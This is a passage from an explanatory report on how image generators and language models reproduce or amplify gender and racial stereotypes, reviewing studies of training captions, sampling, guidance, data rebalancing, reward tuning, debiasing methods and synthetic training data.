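In the training data, however, women appear in 40% of the engineer pictures whose captions state gender and only 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state gender either, so the second group is the better comparison. Women then make up 10% of both the training and the generated pictures, 40 points below an even split, and amplification is zero. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 survey, nonetheless gives the drop from 25% in the training data to 10% in the generated pictures as its example of amplification.

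An occupation that went from 60% women in the training data to 40% in the output would score zero on this formula despite the change in majority, since both figures are ten points from 50%. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out of their averages every occupation whose majority changed from one sex to the other. Those may be some of the most interesting cases, because many roles that are mostly female in LAION-400M come out mostly male in Stable Diffusion.

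### Why captions mention a woman's gender more often

The captions show clear signs of reporting bias. Among the training pictures of mechanics, captions stated the person's gender for 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men. Across all the occupations, captions used explicit female terms less often where women were more common in the pictures (a correlation of −0.46).

These rates are enough to produce the pattern seen for engineers. Suppose a dataset has 200 pictures of mechanics, of which 50 show women. (The 25% is invented, but the caption rates are the real ones.)

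| Caption | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States gender | 34 | 45 | 43% |
| Doesn't state gender | 16 | 105 | 13% |
| All | 50 | 150 | 25% |

A generator that reproduced the second row perfectly would draw women for 13% of the prompts that say only "a mechanic". A researcher who compared this with the 25% in the bottom row would find 12 percentage points of amplification, even though the model had not exaggerated its training data.

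### How much amplification is left

For the full experiment, Seshadri and colleagues used four prompts for each of 62 occupations, asking for the person's face, a portrait, the person smiling and the person at work. They generated 500 pictures per prompt, or 124,000 per model, and compared them with 500 training pictures per occupation. They kept only pictures with a single face whose gender CLIP predicted with at least 90% probability.

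The first comparison used training pictures drawn at random from all those with the occupation in the caption. The second excluded captions that stated gender, which were more than half. The third kept those captions but replaced the random sample with the 500 captions most similar to the prompt, as measured by text embeddings. This helps with words that have several meanings. For example, captions containing "president" often refer to the head of a company or an association, while the prompt tends to produce a US head of state. The final comparison combined both restrictions.

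| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar ones that don't state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The averages combine prompts with very different results. In version 1.4, amplification for "a photo of the face of" fell from 10.2 points to 1.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For "a portrait photo of" it fell by only about half, from 17.6 to 8.7. Small changes of wording can even change which gender appears more often. A "portrait photo" of an attorney usually showed a man, but an attorney "at work" was more often a woman. Any single figure for how much a model amplifies bias therefore depends heavily on the prompts used.

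Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts, generating ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because the model drew the correct gender 98% of the time when a caption stated it. For captions that didn't state the person's gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures are small but significantly different from zero. The researchers describe this experiment as a lower bound, since nobody prompts a generator with its own training captions, and a caption can hint at a person's sex by mentioning clothes or a beard.

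Some of the remaining amplification could also come from associations that CLIP, the text encoder, learned from its own undisclosed training data. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate this effect from the rest.

### What the correction leaves unchanged

The correction does not change the pictures users get. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten, although a quarter of the training pictures of engineers show women. But the correction attributes this gap to the captions rather than to the generator, so a developer could respond by rewriting the captions to resemble what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

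It is less clear how often people write such prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper about the limits of natural language for giving instructions, describes Midjourney users who start with a prompt as short as "a cat" and add detail over repeated attempts. But the prompts in DiffusionDB, a public collection written by Stable Diffusion users, average 38 tokens, according to *PromptMap* (2025). That is far longer than the prompts in most bias studies. Length is still a poor guide to what a prompt specifies, because the details users add are often about lighting, style and camera angle. A 40-word description of an engineer can easily not specify the engineer's sex.

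The mismatch between training captions and users' prompts may be wider in newer generators. Many developers now train on long captions written by another model, and *i1* (2026), which documents a fully open generator, reports that models trained only on long captions did poorly with short prompts. A 200-word caption will presumably mention whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. If nearly every caption does so, few will resemble the prompt "an engineer", which doesn't specify gender, and the output will depend on how the generator handles a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

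The size of the gap also depends heavily on the baseline. In Gupta and Brown's comparison with the US workforce, Stable Diffusion 1.5 underrepresented women by an average of 27 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues' strictest comparison with the training data gives 3.6 points for the same model. The two studies used different occupations, and the second figure excludes reversals, such as female social workers drawn as men, which account for some of the largest gaps in the first. Even so, most of the shortage of women was probably already present in the training pairs.

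### Generators that take no prompt

Training a generator without captions is a way to find out whether the image model adds a distortion of its own. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on two labelled datasets, CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities) and DeepFashion (pictures of clothes). The models received only the pictures and produced random new ones. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures at each stage of training and used the same classifier to label them and a set of real pictures. For each attribute, they measured

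shift = |share in generated pictures − share in real pictures|

The average shift for clear-cut attributes, such as "male" and "wearing a hat", was 0.71 percentage points in CelebA and 0.98 in DeepFashion. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "big nose", it was at least 3.25 points in CelebA and 4.73 in DeepFashion.

Much of the second result may come from the classifier, which gives each face a score and labels it young if the score passes a threshold. Few faces score near the threshold for "male", but many do for "young". If 5% of faces fall just short of the "young" threshold, a generator that makes every face slightly smoother could push them all past it. The share labelled young would then rise by five percentage points, although no face had changed much. Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes into the two groups by how many pictures lay near the threshold,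 so part of the link between the groups and the size of the shift follows from how the groups were defined. Their sorting does agree fairly well with an earlier study of which attributes human labellers disagree about.

The shift is measured without a sign, so it doesn't show whether the generator exaggerated a majority or reduced it. But the difference is less than one point, so any exaggeration was small. Small diffusion models had larger shifts than big ones, as did BigGAN, an older type of generator. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods of generating the pictures and based their main results on the one with smaller shifts, so their figures may be low. They warn that the findings may not hold beyond these two datasets.

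Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) got a quite different result with the same celebrity photographs in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*. They trained a series of generators, each compressing the picture through more stages, called encoding blocks, than the one before, and made 10,000 pictures with each.

| Pictures | Share of women |
|---|---|
| CelebA training data | 58.3% |
| Generator with 2 blocks | 59.7% |
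| 3 blocks | 60.8% |
| 4 blocks | 62.8% |
| 5 blocks | 69.6% |
| 6 blocks | 71.2% |

The deepest model added almost 13 points, and it used no captions or prompts that could have caused the increase. Model size doesn't explain it either, because a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one generated images of women 59.2% of the time.

Hakemi and colleagues compare the effect to a vote among neighbouring training pictures. A shallow model stays close to individual pictures, while a deeper one merges many similar pictures into a more abstract pattern, which tends to take on the majority's features. If votes were independent and 58% of the neighbours were women, as in CelebA, women would be the majority in 62% of groups of three and 70% of groups of nine. This is only an analogy for what happens inside the network, but it predicts the direction of the change.

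Zhang and colleagues varied the width of their networks, while Hakemi and colleagues varied the depth, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Still, if depth generally had such a strong effect, we might expect the large model in the first study, which followed a widely used design, to show some of it. An independent test that varied depth while holding picture quality constant would help explain the difference.

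*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) tested generators trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs divided equally among ten classes. Each class should have made up 10% of the output, but DDPM, one of the first successful diffusion models, drew frogs 19% of the time and dogs and ships about 6% each. EDM, a later and better model, was typically off by about a tenth, or one percentage point per class, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues found for clear-cut attributes. Because the classes were equal, there was no majority to exaggerate, so these errors are a different kind of distortion from the one a stereotype would involve.

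### The number of steps

The same trained model can produce different proportions depending on how someone runs it. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only the sampling settings, which control how the generator turns random noise into a picture. They measured bias as the share of pictures that matched an association in the data, such as the one between lawyers and men.

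For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. A score for picture quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so stopping at that point would lose little quality and produce slightly more pictures of women. There was no comparable figure for lawyers in LAION-5B, so this is a change in bias that can't be called amplification.

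The researchers could measure amplification only in small models with known training data. One model learned handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a particular colour for most examples of each digit. Another learned faces from a dataset in which young people were nearly always women and old people nearly always men. With few sampling steps, both models produced images that matched these associations less often than the training data did. With many steps, the images matched them more often than the data did, provided that the sampler added fresh random noise during sampling. In Stable Diffusion, the number of steps had an effect even without added noise. The results for faces are hard to judge because the paper gives the share of matching faces in the data as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others. If the share was 99.5%, a model could increase it by at most half a percentage point.

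The timing of the added noise also mattered in the digit model, where noise had no effect on the bias at the very start, before the background colour was settled, or near the end, when only details remained. Roos and colleagues suggest that small numerical errors in the early steps lead the generator to rarer results, and that taking more steps removes those errors.

Khilar's results seem at first to show the opposite. EDM's class imbalance was worst when a noisy sampler used the fewest steps, 256, and smaller with 512 or 1,024. Khilar says that using the fewest steps roughly doubled the imbalance, but the published figures suggest a smaller increase, from 0.14 with 1,024 steps to 0.17 with 256. On this scale, 0.10 means that the average class is about 10% too common or too rare.

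The two findings are compatible if coarse sampling simply makes the output less faithful to what the model learned. When 90% of the pictures in a dataset match an association, an error is likely to produce one of the rarer pictures, so the output looks less biased. When the classes are equal in size, any systematic error creates an imbalance. This doesn't explain why Roos and colleagues' models exaggerated the associations in their training data when they took many sampling steps.

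### Guidance

Most image generators use guidance, a setting that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Let s(x, y) be the direction in which the model would change a noisy picture x, given the prompt y, and let s(x, ∅) be the direction it would choose with an empty prompt. The guided direction is

s(x, y) + w [ s(x, y) − s(x, ∅) ]

When the guidance weight w is 0, the model follows the prompt. Increasing w moves the output further from what the model would have drawn with no prompt, which usually makes pictures clearer and less varied.

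The formula implies a change in the proportions of men and women. If one ignores every other difference between the pictures, the odds of a woman become

odds with the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds with no prompt)^w

If a model without guidance draws women for 80% of its nurses and for half of its people when the prompt is empty, the odds that a nurse is a woman are 4 to 1. Guidance with w = 1 would raise those odds to 16 to 1, or 94% women. Real generators shift much less than this, because pictures of nurses differ from other pictures in many ways besides the person's sex, and guided sampling only approximates the ideal.

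Roos and colleagues found the expected pattern in their small models. Bias was lower than in the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and higher with strong guidance. One exception came from the version with ten digits, where 90% of the nines had a grey background but strong guidance removed the grey entirely. Grey is roughly the average of all the colours in that dataset, so moving away from the average meant moving away from grey. Guidance evidently exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt from everything else, which may not be the majority feature.

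This can turn a slight majority of women in an occupation into a majority of men. Suppose that a model draws women 60% of the time with an empty prompt and 55% of the time for "a florist". Because women are less common for florists than with an empty prompt, the formula lowers their share further, to about 40% with w = 3.

Two fairly recent generators seem to behave this way. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, an open generator from late 2025, on 33 occupations at five strengths of guidance. On FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across those strengths averaged 15.9 percentage points. Using 25 occupations and four prompts, they also tested whether stronger guidance increased the share of whichever sex is the majority in each job in the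 US. On FLUX.2, it did so in 96% of cases where men are the majority and 40% of cases where women are. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

Guidance began to favour women only when they made up more than about 61% of the pictures on Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% on FLUX.2. In the ideal formula, that turning point is the share of women the model would draw with no prompt. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards men. The turning points moved to 52% and 50%, and guidance treated the two sexes more alike. This is better evidence of a cause than most comparisons between models, because the researchers changed one thing and the result moved as predicted. This finding may also help explain why generators so often draw men in jobs that women mostly do.

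These results show that guidance has the same effect in current open models, but they don't establish how far those models depart from their training data. Kim and colleagues assume that a generator without guidance reproduces its data. The experiments without prompts offer some support for this assumption on small datasets, but outsiders can't check it for FLUX.2 because its training data are undisclosed. Kim and colleagues also point out that Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification at only one guidance strength, so the remaining 4.35 points of amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may partly reflect that choice.

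For commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, only the developers have the pictures and captions needed for such a comparison. They would have to match the captions to both the user's prompt and the language model's rewritten version of it. If the language model has changed "an engineer" to "a man in a hard hat", the user will see only men, even if the image generator reproduces its training data exactly. Repeatedly training new generators on pictures from older ones could add to any exaggeration, and the next section covers the experiments on this.

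## What happens when the data or later training is changed

If training data cause a model's stereotypes, changing the data should change the stereotypes. Experiments with CLIP-type models support this, although balanced data weakened the stereotypical associations by only 12% to 28%. Corrections after training can change an image generator's pictures much more without changing its training data, so a model's output alone doesn't reliably show what data it learned from.

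### Balancing the data of CLIP-type models

Data rebalancing changes how often each kind of example appears in training. Developers can repeat rare examples, drop common ones or give examples different weights. They may want to adjust a group's overall share of the data (representation) or how often the group appears with a particular subject, such as nursing (association).

Suppose a dataset has 600 pictures of men, 10 of them nurses, and 400 pictures of women, 40 of them nurses. Dropping 230 pictures of men in other roles and 30 of women nurses leaves 370 pictures of each sex, with 10 nurses in each group. This removes both the imbalance between the sexes and the link between sex and nursing, but it also removes three quarters of the pictures of women nurses.

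Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this for many occupations at once. Their algorithm finds a weight q for every image–caption pair so that, as nearly as possible,

average of q (s − π) = 0

average of q (s − π) y = 0

where s is 1 if the pair refers to a woman and 0 if not, π is the share of women they want, and y is 1 if the pair refers to a given occupation. The first condition fixes women's overall share, and the second makes the occupation equally common for both sexes. The researchers then kept or dropped pairs according to their weights, which removed about 10% of the data.

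The researchers trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google dataset. For the main comparison, they trained two larger models of a newer type, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples each. They showed these models a randomly chosen picture of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often a model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap.

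| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one sex about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so 65% of the time.

This is good evidence that the pairings in the data cause some of the association, because the two models differed only in which pairs they learned from. But a gap remains, whereas an ideal CLIP model trained on perfectly balanced pairs would have none. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that a model may still link pilots with men, even if the data don't link them directly, because cockpits look like machines and other pictures link machines with men. Errors in the labels for sex and occupation could also leave some imbalance in the data.

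The researchers tried to break the indirect links by also balancing related objects, such as computers and briefcases. In the smaller models, this reduced the general tendency to favour one sex, but it made the occupational associations worse than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not meet so many conditions at once. The balanced SigLIP model used the version that also balanced objects, so simple balancing might have narrowed its gaps further.

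A model's general preference for men or women depended mostly on the data it saw last, even if that data made up only 10% of training. Its associations between sex and occupation depended on how long it had trained on balanced data, whether early or late. A short final round of balanced training may therefore correct how often CLIP prefers "man" to "woman" but do little to change its association of nurses with women.

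Balancing the data did little harm to the models' quality. The smaller models got better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because the procedure had removed many pictures of people. With better-filtered data and the newer design, the balanced model did slightly better at both tasks. The smaller models could still tell men from women about as well after balancing, so their lower bias did not come from ignoring sex.

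Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a full text-to-image generator, which would require training it at least twice on data that differ only in their balance. The closest evidence comes from the small generators that Roos and colleagues trained on deliberately coloured digits. Those models learned to associate each digit with its colour, which they could only have learned from the dataset. This clearly shows that the data caused the association, but a digit's colour has none of the indirect links that seem to sustain the association between pilots and men.

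### What filters and new captions add or remove

Developers rarely balance their data on purpose, but they nearly always filter them, and filtering can change the balance by accident, as happened with DALL·E 2. The makers of CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned pictures, dropped all subjects that appeared fewer than 100 times. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) points out that this may have removed content about minorities.

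A filter that scores each pair can have a similar effect. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP matched sets of pictures that differed only in the person's apparent race or sex, along with descriptions of traits and occupations. CLIP generally ranked the pictures of Black people last. LAION's developers used CLIP scores to decide which pairs to keep, so a small difference of this kind could have affected who appears in the dataset, although real captions differ from the descriptions in this test. Strict filters magnify small differences in scores. For example, if a filter keeps the top 12% of pairs and scores follow a bell curve, a group whose scores are a hypothetical tenth of a standard deviation lower will lose about a sixth of the pictures it would otherwise have kept.

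Replacing web captions with machine-written ones could remove one association but can also add others. Web captions tend to mention a woman's sex more often than a man's, and machine-written captions that always mention sex would end that difference. Researchers test for added associations by hiding all the gendered words in a set of captions and training a classifier to guess each person's sex from the remaining words. If its guesses are more accurate for machine-written captions than for human ones, the machine-written captions differ more between men and women, perhaps because they mention kitchens more often for women.

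Chen and colleagues ran this test on two older captioning models trained on COCO, a set of photographs captioned by people. On this measure, both models' captions revealed the person's sex 3.6 points more than the human captions did. The models also used a word for the wrong sex in 5% and 11% of their captions. Current captioning models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a photograph of a surgeon in a mask still shows little evidence of the surgeon's sex.

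Rebalancing the training data also reduces bias in captioning models. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) compared ways of changing the COCO dataset before tuning such models on it. Dropping common examples reduced bias more than repeating rare ones did, but it made the captions worse. The paper's own method, tuning on a synthetic training set, reduced bias further and kept caption quality high. These experiments tested only captions, so it is still an inference that training an image generator on the new captions would make its images less stereotyped.

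### Tuning towards a score

After the main training, many developers tune a generator to produce pictures that score well with a reward model, software that estimates how much people would like a picture or how well it fits the prompt. Developers trained one reward model, HPS, on people's choices among pictures from ten generators, and another, ImageReward, on people's rankings of Stable Diffusion's output. The annotators could therefore choose only among pictures that these older generators had produced.

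Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how raising such scores changes a picture. They started with a picture of a person from a particular group and a prompt that didn't mention the group, such as one for a doctor at a hospital. To raise the score, they repeatedly adjusted the random noise the generator had started from, leaving the generator itself unchanged.

With the reward models HPS and ImageReward, classifiers ended up labelling more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as white. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men. A third reward model, PickScore, tended to remove people's clothing. The share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

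For matched pictures of men and women, the scores also correlated with women's share of each occupation in the US, so a picture of a male nurse would tend to score lower than an equally good picture of a female nurse.

These experiments push individual pictures hard towards a high score, while tuning changes the whole model and usually limits how far it can change. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of what happens in a commercial product. But tuning rewards the same scores, so it probably pushes in the same direction, and this effect would not be visible in the training pairs.

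### Correcting a finished generator

Most published remedies leave the original data alone. Some rewrite the prompt, some train the finished model further, and others intervene while it makes a picture. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, describe a method of the last kind, Text Embedding Steering. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied guidance.) For a batch of pictures of CEOs, it works roughly as follows:

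1. Make a quick preview of each picture, and use CLIP to rank the previews by how male or female the person looks.
2. Assign half of the pictures the target "a male person" and the other half "a female person".
3. Start making each picture in 40 steps. From 10% to 50% of the way through, estimate at each step what the finished picture will look like.
4. Compare this estimate with the target, and adjust the embedding of the prompt to bring them closer.
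5. Complete the remaining steps with the adjusted embedding.

The adjustment in the fourth step reduces the loss

L = −λ₁ log[ exp(s_t/τ) / (exp(s_t/τ) + exp(s_o/τ)) ] + λ₂ (1 − s_p) + λ₃ ‖Δ‖²

where s_t, s_o and s_p are CLIP's similarity scores between the estimated picture and the target, the opposite description and the original prompt, and Δ is the change to the embedding. The first term pulls the picture towards the assigned sex. The second keeps the person looking like a CEO, and the third keeps the change small. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the balance between them, and τ sets how sharply the first term reacts.

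The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with six occupations and 100 pictures of each, and repeated the test five times. On a scale where 0 means equal numbers, the imbalance between men and women fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and the imbalance among three racial categories fell from 0.63 to 0.15. A single early adjustment had almost no effect, and nearly all of the improvement came from repeating it at every step.

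The main drawback is slower image generation. On one high-end graphics card, each picture took 37.29 seconds instead of 3.19. At that rate, the 600 pictures in one round of the test take more than six hours instead of about half an hour. Peak memory use also rose, from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes.

The effect on picture quality is less certain. A standard measure of realism improved with the main prompt, but it compares the output with FairFace, a collection of faces chosen to be balanced by race, sex and age. More varied pictures would score better even if none looked more real. With a second wording of the prompt, the score worsened from 275 to 304. But the baseline figures in that test all match figures the paper gives elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the test may compare two different models.

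Kim and colleagues also compared their method with older ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives imbalance scores for the uncorrected model and four methods, including LightFair, which corrects the text encoder.

| Approach | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Adding a request for diversity to the prompt | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning the generator for fairness | 0.38 | 0.20 |
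| LightFair | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Text Embedding Steering | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The scores in the last row are low partly because the method sets each sex as the target for half of the pictures, so they measure how well the steering works. The generator still associates CEOs with men, and balancing a batch doesn't help someone who asks for a single picture. The steering also relies on the associations CLIP learned between images and the words for men and women, which come from OpenAI's undisclosed image-text pairs.

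Luo and colleagues, however, found that the three correction methods in their benchmark had a limited effect, and that newer generators were less biased before any correction. Correction methods are becoming easier to apply to new attributes. *Debias Anything* (2026) connects an unchanged generator to the embedding space of a model trained on pictures and text, so developers need no labelled examples of each group.

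### Animal characters in children's stories

Corrections can also go wrong, as a study of AI-written children's stories may show. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), from the University of Washington, asked six language models to continue a story in up to three sentences. In the opening, one of seven animals says "I must go to the river" (or the farm, kitchen or store). The study collected 23,800 stories and used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

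On average, 57.2% of the stories used "it" or no pronoun, 40.6% used "he" and 2.2% used "she". The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an earlier project that Walsh worked on, provides two sets of human figures for comparison. One covers more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books, and the other comes from some 1,300 people asked to complete the river version of the story. The last column below leaves out the neutral cases.

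| Source | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |
| Survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
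| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

The books are a poor comparison for neutral wording because, as The Pudding notes, it is easier to avoid a pronoun for three sentences than for a whole book. The survey is a closer comparison, though it reached mainly The Pudding's own readers and included only river stories. Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. For the models' river stories alone, 2.8% of which had a female character, the figure is just under five times.

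The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to be neutral to avoid gender bias, and that this removed the female characters. The results for cats and dogs fit that idea. In the river stories, the models were much more neutral than people about cats (89% compared with 53%), which people often think of as female, but less neutral about dogs (36% compared with 43%). A policy of avoiding gender only where it looks like a stereotype could produce this pattern.

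The differences between models fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were less neutral than the people in the survey, yet they wrote almost no female characters. Olmo 3 was the most neutral model, but when it chose a sex, it chose female nearly as often as people did. If the models had only replaced pronouns at random in stories like those from the survey, about 11% of their characters would still have been female.

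Another possibility is that later training made the models less varied in general. If a model exaggerates whatever is already common, the rarest option's share shrinks the most proportionally. Raising each of the survey's three shares to the power of 2.5 and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 58% neutral, 39% male and 3% female, which is very close to the models' average and requires no rule about gender. The match could be a coincidence, since the individual models differ so much. Changing the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less varied, made little difference to the shares, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

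The study does not establish why GPT-5.1 wrote far more male characters than GPT-4o, because OpenAI may have changed both the training text and the later tuning between the two. Walsh says in the University of Washington Information School's *AI nearly erases female animal characters in kids' stories* (2026) that with largely proprietary models "we can only poke at them from the outside", and calls deliberate neutrality a hypothesis. Olmo 3's developers have published the model as it was before the later training, so anyone could test for the cause there by giving both versions the same story and seeing at which stage the female characters disappear.

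A story with gender-neutral wording can still get gendered illustrations. Google's Gemini Storybook, for example, writes and illustrates children's stories. If the text calls a bear "it", whether the bear appears in a bow tie or a dress can depend on a model trained on captioned pictures.

### Generated pictures in the training data

People post generated pictures online, where developers collect them for the next model. Whether this makes stereotypes worse depends on how much the generator exaggerates and how many real pictures remain. Let d₀ be the distance, in percentage points, between men's share of the real pictures and 50%. Suppose that a fraction f of each new dataset is generated, and that a generator multiplies the imbalance in its data by k. The next dataset's imbalance is then

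d_(n+1) = (1 − f) d₀ + f k d_n

and, as long as fk is less than 1, it settles at (1 − f) d₀ / (1 − fk). If 70% of the real pictures show men and k is 1.2, men's share settles at 71% when a fifth of the data are generated and at 75% when half are. At 80%, it keeps rising until no women are left. If k is 1, nothing changes, however many rounds there are. Real generators don't have a fixed k, but the formula shows why a steady supply of real pictures matters.

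Chen and colleagues tested a single round of this. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make a new version of each of the 2.8 million CC3M pictures they could still download, with the original caption as the prompt. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the real pictures and trained OpenCLIP on each mixture. They did this three times and averaged the results.

The results were inconsistent. As the share of generated pictures rose, the models' accuracy at finding the right picture for a caption became more unequal between age groups and less unequal between men and women, while the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. Results for the two captioning models, which the researchers trained on COCO in the same way, were just as inconsistent. As the share of generated pictures rose, one model described people with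 lighter and darker skin more differently, with its score rising from 1.1 to 3.1, but the other showed no such change.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The real data were already unbalanced, with 2,231 white people and only 16 Middle Eastern people in the labelled part of CC3M, so the generated pictures may not have been any worse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also blurred many faces, which would have hidden the person's age or sex from the new model. Newer generators draw faces well, so they probably no longer provide this accidental protection.

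The choice of prompts may be a third reason. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, amplification was below one percentage point, far less than with short prompts such as "an engineer". Chen and colleagues also used captions written for real pictures, so they probably tested generators under the conditions where they exaggerate least. Pictures that people make from short prompts and then post could have a larger effect. The experiment by Chen and colleagues also covered only one round, and its final models were CLIP models and captioners, not image generators.

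### AI-written text on Wikipedia

AI-written text can return to the training data in the same way, and Wikipedia is a likely route because developers trust it and often repeat it in training sets. Wiki Education is a non-profit whose courses bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it used Pangram, software that detects AI-written text, to check all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 6%. None of the flagged articles dated from before the release of ChatGPT, and the share flagged rose with each term.

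Staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles. Only 7% cited sources that did not exist, but more than two thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Such errors are hard to notice, so a chatbot's assumption about a nurse's career or a region's customs could enter an article with a citation that appears to support it.

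Wiki Education did not check the articles for stereotypes, so that risk is an inference. Its participants are mostly newcomers with a course assignment, so 6% is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. Supervision reduced the problem. After Wiki Education began checking edits almost as they happened and warning participants, 5% of participants added AI-written text to live articles in the second half of 2025, compared with the 25% Wiki Education had expected from the trend. Staff removed the text they found.

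At the start of 2026, English Wikipedia's rules banned AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in discussions between editors, and a recent guideline advised against using language models to write new articles. Editors set these rules by consensus and have been tightening them, so they may be stricter now. AI-written text can still remain in articles if nobody recognises it. Wiki Education found that some participants had copied passages from existing articles into their drafts without knowing the passages were AI-written.

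For English, the amounts are small beside the synthetic text that some developers, such as those of Soofi S, add on purpose. Smaller languages are more exposed. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told Jacob Judah, for an article in *MIT Technology Review*, that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Where translation software is trained mostly on Wikipedia, the next version will learn partly from the previous version's mistakes, with little other text to offset them.
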